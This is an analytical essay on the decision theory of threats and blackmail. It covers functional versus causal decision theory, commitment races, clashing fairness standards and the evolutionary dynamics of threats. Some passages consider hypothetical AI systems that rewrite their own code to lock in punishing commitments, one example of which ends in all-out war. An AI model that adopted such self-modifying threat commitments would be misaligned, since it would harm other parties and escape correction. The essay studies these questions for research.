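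Some threateners don't try to predict how their targets will respond. Suppose a share *u* of potential threateners are unresponsive in this way and the rest predict perfectly. A Countess who pays gets a letter from every potential threatener and loses 10 each time, while one who refuses gets letters only from the unresponsive ones and loses an average of 100*u* per potential threatener. Refusing is better only if *u* is below one tenth.

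If 50 of 1,000 potential Barons are unresponsive, a payer loses 10,000 in total and a refuser loses 5,000. But the refuser receives letters only from the 50 Barons her policy could not deter. She never sees the 950 letters it prevented, so from her own experience the policy seems to have failed every time.

If either 5 percent of threateners are unresponsive or threateners misread 5 percent of targets, refusing is clearly the better policy. If both are true, the effects add up and paying becomes slightly better, with an average loss of 9.53 compared with 9.75 for refusing.

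### When most targets pay

So far the Baron has acted on his reading alone. If he is careful, he also considers how common refusers are. Suppose 99 percent of Countesses pay and his readings are 90 percent accurate. Out of 1,000 Countesses, he should expect the following.

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reads as a payer | 891 | 1 |
| Reads as a refuser | 99 | 9 |

Of the 108 he reads as refusers, 99 would pay. That proportion, about 0.917, is just above the 0.909 he needs, so he threatens them as well. He collects 990 from the payers and loses 900 on the refusers, for a net gain of 90. The nine refusers, whom he read correctly, also lose 900 between them. The threats against these nine are mistaken, although he made no error of reasoning.

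Refusing doesn't help a Countess in this population, because the Baron threatens her whether or not he reads her as a refuser. An updateless Countess who understands this pays. The Baron spares those he reads as refusers only when more than 1 Countess in 91 is a refuser. This threshold is 1 in 191 if his readings are 95 percent accurate, and 1 in 991 if they are 99 percent accurate.

Refusers therefore protect one another. FDT agents can take this into account because they consider what would happen if everyone running their procedure chose differently. Suppose the Baron's readings are 95 percent accurate and 1 Countess in 100 follows FDT. If the FDT Countesses all refuse, they lose 5 each on average, because he spares the ones he reads correctly. If they all pay, they lose 10 each, because he has nobody to spare. But if only 1 in 1,000 follows FDT, even a joint refusal doesn't change what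 he does, so they should pay.

If the Baron spares anyone he predicts will refuse to pay, everyone who would pay has a reason to look like a refuser. The better they do this, the less reliable his predictions become.

### Punishing refusers as an example

A threatener who deals with many people may punish refusers even when he correctly predicted that they would refuse. In *Blackmail, continued*, Armstrong gives the example of American prosecutors who pile up charges so that the accused will plead guilty to a lesser one. To keep the threat credible, they occasionally have to try someone who refuses the deal and ask for an enormous sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that she will refuse isn't safe, because the prosecutors can make an example of her.

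Armstrong describes two cases in which the problem would disappear. If all defendants were updateless, they would all refuse, and the threat would be pointless. If everyone were perfectly rational and could read everyone else's mind, punishing updateless defendants would have no effect on the others, so prosecutors would leave the updateless ones alone. Neither condition holds, and Armstrong concludes that even a perfect updateless agent must sometimes give in.

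The Baron can gain by making an example of Countesses who he is certain will refuse. Suppose he knows exactly which 10 of his 1,000 Countesses are refusers. Threatening them costs him 1,000, but he loses more than that if sparing them leads more than 100 of the 990 payers to stop paying. In that case, he threatens the refusers to keep the others paying. These threats are not mistaken, because his model of each target is correct.

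Readers of *Blackmail, continued* suggested that refusers would be safe, however few, if they could prove that they refuse threats. One reply was that payers must also know the threatener can tell refusers from payers, or they will take his leniency as a sign that anyone can refuse. Proof is also hard to provide. A doctor in Finland described relatives who threaten complaints and bad press unless a fairly healthy patient goes straight to a nursing home. The doctor doesn't give in to such threats, but has occasionally done what a threatener wanted because it was medically right, which looks like giving in to anyone watching.

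Another reader compared a prosecutor to a short computer program that threatens everybody and seeks the maximum sentence for anyone who refuses, regardless of what the defendant signals. The reply was that prosecutors follow this script because it works and their superiors reward them for it. Both may be right, since a threatener can ignore a single refusal but respond to many. One defendant can't change the script, but mass refusal might, because the courts could not try everyone who now pleads guilty.

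### Agents that turn themselves into stones

If targets give in to unresponsive threateners, agents gain by becoming unresponsive. Mikhail Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends responding to a threat in the same way even if it comes from a stone with "Threat" written on it, meaning a player whose behaviour is fixed. Agents who ignore what is behind a threat will receive fewer threats from such players.

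One reader objected that a driver swerves when a boulder rolls towards her, and would also swerve for an animal too simple to predict what she will do. If followers of functional decision theory (FDT) and related theories do the same, other agents have an incentive to look like boulders, or to avoid learning anything about their targets. Another reader noted that firms already do something similar when they use customer service staff who have no authority to negotiate. Similarly, the Baron could leave his letter with a servant and order him to deliver it regardless of what anyone learns about the Countess.

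Samin replied that the cause of the boulder matters. The driver should swerve for a boulder that came loose by itself. But if someone made the boulder to influence drivers, or turned himself into one because he expected some of them to swerve, it is a threat, and she should not give way, even if he wasn't thinking of her in particular. In the discussion of *The Blackmail Equation*, a reader suggested a similar rule, that the Countess pay only those who would threaten her even if she were certain to refuse, and exclude anyone who had deliberately become like that.

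The rule removes the incentive to become a stone, provided that the Countess can tell natural stones from manufactured ones. Suppose she can't. If she refuses every stone, she loses 100 to each natural one, but nobody has a reason to manufacture any. If she pays, she loses 10 to every stone, natural or manufactured. Refusing is better only if paying would attract more than nine manufactured stones for every natural one, so that natural stones made up less than one tenth of the total, the same limit as before.

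If she has some way to inspect them, it doesn't need to be very good. Suppose she pays unless her inspection shows that the stone is manufactured, and the inspection catches a fraction *c* of these. A Baron who turns himself into a stone can expect

10(1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 10 − 110*c*,

which is negative once *c* is above 1/11. An inspection that catches one manufactured stone in ten is enough to make the trick unprofitable. (Proposals to pay threateners only with a certain probability use the same arithmetic.) But it deters the Baron only if he knows about the inspection and expects to bear the loss himself. And whenever the Countess mistakes a natural stone for a manufactured one, she loses 100 when she could have lost 10.

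The distinction can be hard to draw even with full information, as the prosecutor's script shows. Perhaps nobody designed the script to exploit defendants. Prosecutors who happened to follow it may have won more promotions, and younger colleagues may then have copied them. Samin's rule covers a threatener whom somebody shaped to influence targets, but its implications are less clear when the threatener was shaped by years of targets giving in.

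A commenter connected with the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing harmful threats, raised a more general doubt. A fixed policy of refusal benefits the Countess because it gives the Baron a reason not to threaten her. An updateless Baron can use the same argument to justify a fixed policy of threatening, since that gives her a reason to pay. The commenter allowed that something, such as cooperation among targets, might break this symmetry in their favour, but thought that other differences might favour threateners.

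Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky calls the winning position a "superior epistemic vantage". The Baron has it if he works out how the Countess would respond to each of his tactics, while she takes his choice as given. Two agents can't both have it over each other, so each has a reason to fix its policy before the other does, which is how commitment races start.

### Whether to refuse once the threat is real

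In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to refusing blackmailers even where refusal works as a deterrent. In his example, a blackmailer will keep a ruinous secret in return for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. An agent following functional decision theory refuses because people who refuse seldom face blackmail. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

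The example is less damaging to FDT than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million of the agents who would refuse. No human blackmailer is that accurate, so in practice FDT agents would pay.

But the objection also applies to less extreme cases. If the Baron reads policies correctly 95 percent of the time, 1,000 refusers receive 50 letters and lose 5,000 in total, while 1,000 payers receive 950 letters and lose 9,500. Each of the 50 refusers who receive a letter would save 90 by paying. The two sides can agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether to judge the choice by the results for those 50 or for all 1,000. Schwarz compares agents who face the same choice, however they came to face it, and on that comparison CDT does better. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often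 do better on average across a population, and admits that neither side can prove its standard from neutral premises.

Several defenders of FDT replied under Schwarz's post. One argued that an infallible blackmailer would never send an FDT agent the letter, so the case would be impossible. With a fallible blackmailer, the commenter added, such cases are rare, and the agent gains more by deterring other letters than it loses when one arrives. Schwarz answered that he had always meant a fallible blackmailer.

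Another defender, whom a commenter quoted, argued that the person deliberating may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, where her refusal ensures that the real victim never gets a letter. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defender's argument has some force if the blackmailer predicts people by running detailed copies of them, since a copy might not know that it was one, but very little if he relies on gossip.

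Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on every "fair" problem, meaning one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They concede that agents can do badly under any theory if somebody punishes them for following it, and that they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz thinks the idea favours FDT from the start, because a defender of CDT will say that the outcome also depends on things outside the agent's control, such as a letter that has already arrived.

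He also suggests changing what an agent wants so that it resists blackmail. If the Countess would suffer more than 90 from the humiliation of paying, she refuses by ordinary CDT reasoning, and a Baron who knows about her pride leaves her alone. To him, a proud Countess and an updateless one look alike. They act differently when the Baron misreads her or makes threats regardless of how she would respond. The updateless Countess then pays if paying has the higher expected payoff, but the proud one still refuses, and she and the Baron each lose 100.

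### What the theories cannot yet calculate

The limits derived above treat the Baron's accuracy as a single number, but the Countess's best policy can differ between two equally accurate Barons. Suppose one predicts what she will do by working through her reasoning, and is right 95 percent of the time. The other knows only that 95 percent of the women in her family refuse, and predicts that she will too. A different policy would probably have changed the first Baron's prediction but not the second's, so refusing protects her only from the first.

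An FDT agent therefore needs to know which events depend on the output of its procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph of these dependencies, and they call working one out from observation perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes part of the theory more precise by describing CDT, EDT and FDT with a single kind of diagram, so that readers can compare their calculations directly, but someone still has to supply the right diagram.

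An FDT agent also has to suppose something mathematically impossible. If its procedure yields "refuse", imagining that it yields "pay" is like imagining that a sum has a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical problem, since mathematicians reason well enough about conjectures that may turn out to be false. Schwarz is less hopeful, because in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false statement. If the procedure had yielded "pay", it would follow both that the letter came and that it didn't. He adds that nobody has said which of the procedure's other outputs should stay the same when one of them changes.

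Researchers have made more progress on problems with a fixed predictor. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent, designed to do well in the worst case compatible with what it knows, on Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle, an open box holds $1, and a closed box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the open one behind. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking only the closed box. A predictor with accuracy *α* expects it to do so with probability *p*(2*α* − 1) + (1 − *α*). The agent's expected reward is therefore

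10[*p*(2*α* − 1) + 1 − *α*] + (1 − *p*),

which rises with *p* when *α* is above 0.55. So the agent should always take only the closed box above that accuracy, and should always take both below it. In the tests it consistently found the best policy.

Unlike that predictor, which follows a fixed rule and has nothing to gain or lose, the Baron has something at stake and may be choosing his own policy in light of the Countess's. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that FDT should choose whole policies instead of single acts, and that the difference matters when several agents are involved, but they leave it out of their equations. Armstrong wrote simple programs for the Baron and the Countess that can examine each other's code. They predict each other correctly because the Countess takes the Baron's tactic as given. Armstrong warns that with other opponents the programs may run forever,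 as they would if each tried to finish simulating the other before deciding.

In the discussion of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a reader asked whether anyone could state a version of these theories precisely enough to derive the recommended outcomes mathematically. Another recalled hearing Yudkowsky call this an open problem. Until someone solves it, there is no proof that an updateless Baron would stay silent and an updateless Countess would refuse to pay. The same game has an equilibrium in which the Baron threatens and the Countess pays.

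## Why do agents commit themselves before they understand each other?

The Baron and the Countess prefer different equilibria, and whoever commits first can bring about the one they prefer. If the Countess binds herself never to pay and the Baron finds out in time, he keeps quiet and both get 0. If he binds himself to reveal the affair unless she pays, and she finds out before binding herself, she does best to pay the 10. But if each commits before learning what the other has done, he threatens, she refuses, and they both lose 100.

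Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Such an agent adapts to any commitment it learns about, so others can steer it by committing first. Each agent therefore wants to commit itself before it learns much about the other, when its model of the other is worst.

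The pressure to hurry depends on how fast each agent expects the other to move. Suppose the Baron and the Countess each think there is a 5 percent chance that the other has already committed, and expect the other to notice any new commitment in time to adapt to it. If the Baron commits now, his expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. He could instead spend a week finding out whether she has committed, but she may commit during that week. If she does so with probability *w*, his expected payoff from waiting is 9.5(1 − *w*), so he should commit now if *w* is above 0.53. By the same reasoning, she should commit now if she thinks there is more than a 0.53 chance that he will commit this week. Each of them hurries if they expect the other to hurry, and if they both commit on the same morning, neither can notice the other's commitment in time to adapt.

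According to Kokotajlo, whether an agent commits "first" depends on how much it has learned about the other's commitments by the time it makes its own, not on the clock. If the Baron commits on Monday and the Countess commits on Tuesday without having heard, she hasn't adapted to him. An agent can also learn about a commitment by predicting it. If the Countess thinks carefully about the Baron, she may conclude that he has probably already left a letter with the editor, and that she should pay. If she foresees that she might reach this conclusion, she has a reason to commit before she has finished thinking.

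Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each can gain by committing a little sooner. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a pot of money grow. Both gain if the pot grows, but each would like to end the game just before the other does.

### A game of Chicken

The standard model of such a race is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each must swerve or hold course. In each pair of payoffs, the first driver's comes first.

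| | Second driver swerves | Second driver holds course |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | (0, 0) | (−1, 5) |
| First driver holds course | (5, −1) | (−100, −100) |

A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins 5, because the other driver would rather swerve and lose 1 than crash and lose 100. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Now suppose that neither can see what the other has done. If a driver thinks the other will swerve with probability *s*, her expected payoffs are

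hold course: 5*s* − 100(1 − *s*) = 105*s* − 100
swerve: −(1 − *s*) = *s* − 1.

Holding course is better only if *s*, the probability that the other driver swerves, is above 99/104, or about 0.95. Two drivers who each put *s* at 0.96 will both hold course, because each expects to gain 0.8 on average by doing so and to lose 0.04 by swerving. Each then loses 100.

Two drivers playing chicken crash because each thought the other was more cautious. Either could have avoided the crash by assuming that the other reasoned as she did, but a driver who swerves for this reason loses to anyone who doesn't assume the same.

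The threshold also depends on how much a driver minds crashing. If she would lose only 10 in a crash, she should hold course whenever *s* is above 9/14, or about 0.64. Agents with little to lose from conflict will therefore commit on much weaker evidence.

A driver can wear a blindfold to protect herself against the other driver throwing out his steering wheel, since a commitment she can't see can't influence her. If both drivers wear blindfolds and both know it, neither gains anything by throwing out the wheel. But they still have to choose whether to swerve, based only on their earlier beliefs. If each thinks there is a 0.96 chance that the other will swerve, both drive straight and crash.

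### Choices that were right at the time

A crash is worse for both drivers than some agreement they could have made. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that expecting intelligent agents always to find such an agreement confuses two standards. A strategy is optimal ex post if it in fact leaves the agent best off, and optimal ex ante if it was the best choice given the agent's uncertainty at the time. Conflict is wasteful ex post by definition, but risking it can still be the best choice ex ante, as it was for the Baron who rightly gave his threat a 95 percent chance of success.

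Agents would still have a reason to commit early even if they agreed about each other's strength and what a fight would destroy. Suppose two agents both want a pie worth 100. A fight would destroy 80 of it, and each agent is equally likely to win what remains. Each can expect 10 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 10. Each can therefore hold out for nearly 90, and has a reason to commit to that demand before hearing the other's.

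DiGiovanni also distinguishes bargaining from problems in which the agents already agree on what to aim for. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they can verify each other's commitments, each can commit to cooperating only if the other does, and neither has a reason to betray. Such conditional commitments don't settle a game of Chicken, because the drivers disagree about who should swerve.

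### Two standards of fairness

An agent might try to stay out of the race by committing only to resist unfair treatment. In an example by Kokotajlo, two AI systems think about game theory for a while, and each then modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

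These are two well-known rules for dividing the gains from an agreement, and they can clash. Suppose the Baron and the Countess jointly inherit a house and must agree how to share it. If they fail, both get 0. The Baron can get at most 10, and each 1 he gives up adds 2 to the Countess's payoff, up to her maximum of 8. If *x* is his payoff and *y* is hers, the best agreements lie on the line *y* = 20 − 2*x*, with *x* between 6 and 10.

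The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains. On this line the product falls as *x* rises above 6, so the solution is (6, 8), with a product of 48. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum payoffs, which are 10 and 8, so *y* = 0.8*x*. Setting 0.8*x* equal to 20 − 2*x* gives about (7.14, 5.71), or 71 percent of the maximum for each.

Each can defend the solution they prefer. The Countess can say that moving from the Nash solution to the other one would cut her payoff by 29 percent to raise the Baron's by 19 percent. The Baron can say that the Nash solution gives her everything she can use and him only 60 percent of what he could have had. If both commit to their preferred solution, he demands 7.14 and she demands 8, but his demand would leave her at most 5.71. Each sees the other's demand as bullying and punishes it, although neither set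 out to exploit anyone.

If each had committed to the other's standard, he would have asked for 6 and she for 5.71, and they would have had something left over. So the conflict arises only when each insists on the more favourable standard for their own claim. That may be common, since an agent with little time to think may settle on the first principle that supports its claim.

DiGiovanni discusses a procedure Yudkowsky proposed for such disagreements. Each agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, then makes a series of offers, each worse for itself and very slightly worse for the other. They settle where the two series meet. In the example, this is just below (6, 5.71), so the Baron and the Countess each get roughly what the other considers their fair share. This wastes part of the house, but both do much better than 0. Neither gains by starting from a greedier idea of fairness,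 because each one's payoff depends on the other's standard.

The difficulty is getting both to take part. A Baron who is confident that the Countess would back down can expect more than 6 without the procedure. He may also worry that she will demand more once she knows a disagreement can't end in disaster. She could promise not to, but as DiGiovanni points out, she would have to convince him that she would have made the same demand if he had stayed out.

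### Whether updateless agents need to race

An updateless agent can wait until a threat arrives and then do whatever it would have judged best to commit to beforehand, but this only works if others can tell that it is updateless. Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is itself like making many commitments at once. Agents that can modify themselves therefore have a reason to become updateless early.

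DiGiovanni argues that the conflict would remain even if both agents were updateless and knew it. If each ignores the other's demand to avoid being influenced by it, they are in the same position as the blindfolded drivers. Each relies on its prior, meaning its beliefs before it learned anything about this opponent. In the game above, an updateless driver holds course if her prior probability that the other swerves is above 0.95. They avoid a crash if only one driver's prior probability is above this limit, but they crash if both are, and being updateless doesn't prevent that.

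Yudkowsky argues that updateless agents have no reason to fear information, because they respond to each fact as their earlier selves would have wanted. This is a fair point, but the race concerns which facts an agent allows to change its actions. If the Countess lets the Baron's commitment change her answer, she gives him a reason to commit, and if she doesn't, she loses 100 whenever he has already committed. She has to choose between these policies before she looks, because a choice made afterwards would depend on what she saw, and the Baron could take advantage of that.

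Yudkowsky also holds that commitment races happen only between agents that give in to anyone who appears committed. An agent can instead ask for a fair share, and refuse unfair demands just often enough that nobody gains by committing to one early. Samin, who recommends the same policy in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, expects almost no commitment races between advanced AIs.

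DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy and argues that it solves the problem only under one of two conditions. One is that nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt the policy and agree on what is fair. This may not hold, because some agents may have to bargain before they are very capable, and two agents that follow the same decision theory may still model a situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. There may also be no single best way to bargain, because what works depends on whom an agent meets. An agent that has mostly met pushovers will learn different habits from one that has mostly met fanatics.

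The other condition is that the opponent chooses its demand in response to the Fair Policy. But if the opponent believes that most agents will give in to a demand that can't be changed, it may be as unwilling to adjust as the agent following this policy.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, since DiGiovanni also expects extreme demands to be unusual. Such demands are riskier than fair ones because fewer kinds of agents will accept them. Yudkowsky's policy should deter any agent that foresees it and cares about the result, but it can't deter an agent that has already committed itself. Yudkowsky has also said that he doesn't know how to derive such a policy from first principles, so it is hard to tell how far the policy extends beyond simple games.

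### Possibilities that nobody thought of

Some early commitments turn out badly because an agent failed to think of a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) examines what an updateless agent should do when it later thinks of that possibility. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of, and switches to the best policy under that prior.

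The example of a game of Chicken in which one player predicts the other also applies to the Countess. Suppose she assumes at first that every Baron can foresee her policy, so she adopts a policy of refusal and expects no letters. Then a letter arrives, and she first considers that some Barons might make threats whatever her policy is.

If she is open-minded, she asks what share of unresponsive Barons she should have assumed before any letter came. As before, she pays if that share is above one tenth, which is also the threshold in the game that Macé and colleagues analyse. The letter itself is strong evidence that this Baron is unresponsive, but she can't use that evidence and remain updateless.

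An ordinary Baron can exploit her open-mindedness. If he foresees that a letter will make her think of unresponsive Barons and pay, he sends one, and she loses 10. He would have left a closed-minded Countess alone. She could protect herself by ignoring any new idea that would make her exploitable in this way. But if she now thinks she should have assumed that 20 percent of Barons are unresponsive, ignoring the idea means sticking to a policy of refusal that costs her 20 on average, when paying would cost 10.

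Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both optimal under the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the optimal policy and accept that others will sometimes exploit it. This choice is reasonable if new ideas usually come from experience or reflection, but less attractive if opponents can choose which ideas to plant.

An open-minded agent can correct a commitment it made out of ignorance. If the Countess had never heard of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, she might revise her idea of bullying when the Baron explained it. Open-mindedness doesn't help two agents that know both solutions and still prefer different ones. It may also be unstable. Macé and colleagues note that other agents might find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate. A closed-minded policy would then be a more effective commitment, and open-minded agents would have a reason to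 become closed-minded before their opponents did.

### Whether capable agents would avoid the race

People make threats and fight destructive battles less often than this reasoning might suggest. Kokotajlo replies that people are bad at binding themselves. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly this would have gone if she had been able to make any commitment she liked. An AI system might bind itself by changing its own code, and others might find its commitments easier to verify. It might also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to worry about its reputation. Besides, people do make brutal threats and fight destructive battles, especially where no authority restrains them.

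The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that a superintelligent AI would not need to hurry to commit. It only has to do so before it reads the other side's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for anyone else to simulate. That leaves it time to choose a commitment that does little damage if it turns out to be incompatible with the other side's.

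In the post's example, two agents divide a pie, and each commits to a demand without looking at the other's. If the demands add up to more than 100 percent, each agent destroys any part of the other's share that exceeds what its own demand leaves over. Each also destroys a further 0.5 percent of the pie, from the other's share, for every 1 percent by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 percent, both end up with 47 percent. Without the second penalty, an agent could demand 70 percent at no risk, in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30.

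How well this works depends on how much the demands overlap. If both agents demand *d* percent, with *d* between 50 and about 67, each ends up with 200 − 3*d*. Two agents that demand 60 percent each get only 20, and if both demand more than two thirds, they destroy the whole pie. If one demands 70 and the other 50, they end up with 30 and 10. The rule penalizes greed, but it also penalizes the agent that made a fair demand. The post's answer is that superintelligent agents would guess each other's demands well enough to keep the overlap small.

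A day after posting the solution, the author gave it a 75 percent chance of working, because an agent might be unable to think clearly about its own commitment without imagining the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by that agent. Three days later the author described a possibly fatal flaw. Each agent could add an exception to its policy and give in to any opponent that had fixed its demand before that opponent could know about the exception. If agents generally adopt this exception, those that commit blindly to large demands win, even though the exception seems harmless because it can't encourage anyone who doesn't know about it. The author now claims only that graded penalties can stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

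Greater intelligence might also help less here than in other tasks. Improving at Go helps a program beat humans but not copies of itself. Similarly, more capable agents can find better ways both to reach agreement and to get a larger share, and it is unclear which ability grows faster.

Even if very capable agents would eventually solve the problem, they might inherit commitments from when they were less capable. In the comments on his 2023 post, DiGiovanni gives this as one reason to study commitment races now. People might build a bad bargaining policy into early AI systems, for instance by training them to follow the Fair Policy with no safeguard for meeting an agent with a different idea of fairness.

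## How can a pattern of threats persist when it leaves agents worse off?

Bad bargaining habits can persist even after agents learn what they didn't know when the habits formed. If most targets give in, a threatener does best to keep threatening and a target does best to keep giving in, so no agent gains by changing its behavior alone. Whether such an equilibrium is bad depends on whose payoffs count. The table shows average payoffs per meeting when Barons always carry out a threat that a Countess defies.

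| | Baron | Countess | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threats, and every Countess pays | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Threats, and 1 Countess in 20 refuses | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 |

When every Countess pays, the Barons gain exactly what the Countesses lose, so threats hurt the Countesses but don't change the two sides' combined total. If 1 Countess in 20 refuses on principle, the total falls, because each exposure leaves the pair 200 worse off. The Barons still gain overall, so they have no reason to want the threats to end.

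Threats can leave everyone worse off when the same people make and receive them. Suppose each person makes one threat and receives one, and 1 in 20 still refuses to pay. Those who pay gain 4.5 on average from the threat they make and lose 10 from the one they receive, and those who refuse lose far more. They would all prefer a world without threats, but anyone who was the only one to stop would give up an average gain of 4.5.

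### Why a lone refuser changes nothing

A Baron's threat is worth making only if the chance that his target will pay is more than 10/11. If the Barons can't tell which Countesses will refuse, this means that *f*, the share who refuse, must be below 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Below this limit, the Barons threaten everyone. A Countess who starts refusing loses 100 instead of 10, and the Barons carry on as before. She would do better to go back to paying, and so would the few others who refuse with her. The equilibrium is therefore locally stable, meaning that play returns to it after a small departure. But if enough Countesses refuse at once to push *f* above 1/11, and the Barons notice, the threats stop.

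In a town of 1,000 Countesses, threats are still profitable when 90 refuse to pay. The Barons collect 9,100 from the others and lose 9,000 on the refusers. The refusers also lose 9,000 between them, when paying would have cost them 900, and they protect nobody. One more refuser would make the threats unprofitable. A Countess who knew that exactly 90 others refused would therefore join them, since the threats would stop and she would save 10. If only 50 others refused, the threats would continue, and she would lose 100 by refusing instead of 10 by paying.

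Larger demands make the threats harder to end. If the Barons ask for 50 instead of 10, a third of the Countesses must refuse before threats become unprofitable. The share needed to end all threats is also higher if the Barons can partly recognise refusers, because they can spare some refusers and keep threatening everyone else.

### Why refusal fades once the threats stop

When nobody makes threats, Countesses who would refuse to pay do as well as those who would pay. Occasional mistaken threats are then enough to make refusal less common. If newly arrived Barons misjudge the town, and each Countess has a 1 percent chance per year of receiving a threat from one of them, a Countess who refuses loses 1 a year on average and one who pays loses 0.1. If Countesses tend to copy whoever is doing better, some who would have refused switch to paying.

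The other Barons don't react until the share of refusers falls below 1/11, when threats become profitable again. If every Countess then receives one threat a year, refusing costs an extra 90 a year instead of 0.9, and the remaining refusers stop refusing about a hundred times as fast.

A standard model of such copying is the replicator dynamic, in which a strategy spreads or shrinks at a rate proportional to the gap between its payoff and the average payoff. If each Countess receives a mistaken threat with probability *m*, the ratio of refusers to payers shrinks at a rate proportional to 90*m*. Halving the number of mistakes doubles the time before threats return but doesn't prevent their return. Starting with a larger majority of refusers helps little, because their share takes only three times as long to fall to 1/11 from 99 percent as from 50 percent.

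Refusal can survive if something keeps producing new refusers. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, studied this in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers to split some money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In their simplified version, a high offer gives both players 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if she accepts, and gives both 0 if she refuses. The Baron and the Countess play a game with the same structure, with silence in place of the high offer and a threat in place of the low one.

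Proposers and responders both follow the replicator dynamic, except that a small fraction of each mistake the game for a different one and choose at random. Confused proposers sometimes make low offers, which hurt refusers more than accepters, just as mistaken threats do. Confused responders refuse half the time, which adds refusers. The ratio of the two error rates determines which effect is larger, even if both rates are tiny. Gale and colleagues found that refusal can survive only if responders are more than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as error-prone as proposers, and only if refusal starts out common enough.

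With the payoffs of the Baron and the Countess, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.9. If Countesses are three times as error-prone as Barons, the share of refusers can settle at about 39 percent, and threats stay rare. If both sides are equally error-prone, the share of refusers falls until threats return.

Targets may make more errors than threateners, because people take less care over choices that matter less. While threats are rare, a Countess's policy hardly affects her payoff, but if 39 percent of Countesses refuse, a Baron loses about 33 per threat. When Gale and colleagues made error rates depend on the stakes, many starting points led proposers in the full ultimatum game to offer a little over 20 percent of the money. They warn against taking that figure seriously, because it depends on details of the model. They also expect random shocks to eventually lead responders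 to accept offers of almost nothing, though probably too late to matter in experiments.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* that the result comes mainly from how the model generates errors. A demand drawn at random from the whole range is usually higher than what responders currently insist on, so errors keep pushing demands up. When they let errors change a strategy only slightly, the results changed significantly. In the case of the Countess, errors alone could never sustain enough refusers if fewer than 1 in 11 confused Countesses refused.

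The model also fits experiments poorly. It implies that most responders would accept almost any offer and that the higher a demand is, the fewer responders would make it, but Akdeniz and van Veelen report that laboratory results don't show this pattern. They conclude that an explanation has to include some real benefit from refusing. One possible benefit is that proposers can find out who refuses and offer them more. The updateless Countess relies on the same benefit when she faces a Baron who can read her.

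### Beliefs that nobody tests

The explanations so far hold even if everyone understands the situation perfectly. False beliefs can also keep threats going, if the threats prevent people from finding out that they are wrong.

A Countess might pay a Baron 10 a year because of a threat that he hasn't committed to and wouldn't carry out if she refused. She is 90 percent sure that he would carry it out, in which case she would lose 100. She expects five more demands, so she would lose 50 by paying them all, compared with an expected loss of 90 from refusing now. She pays, and so never learns that she would have lost nothing by refusing. With these beliefs, she would refuse only if she expected more than nine demands.

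Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) defines it as a situation in which every strategy in use is a best response to beliefs that are correct about what happens when an agent uses that strategy. Beliefs about what other strategies would lead to can be wrong. A Nash equilibrium also requires each player to be right about what would happen if she alone acted differently. The Countess's payments don't meet that standard, because she would refuse to pay if she knew how the Baron would respond.

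Accidents sometimes provide evidence that a belief is mistaken. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a non-technical book on economics, describes a government that wrongly thinks low inflation causes high unemployment, so it keeps inflation high and never discovers its mistake. Real governments did get some evidence because inflation was occasionally low by chance, but they took a long time to learn from it. Similarly, if one Countess forgets to pay a bluffing Baron and tells her friends that nothing happened, they may realize that he is bluffing.

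Fudenberg and Levine asked which false beliefs can survive even among patient, rational people who try things out. Their example is a law in the Code of Hammurabi under which an accused man had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, but if he survived, the accuser was put to death. In their simplified model, accusers wrongly believe that the river drowns the guilty and spares the innocent, so they accuse only the guilty, and this deters crime.

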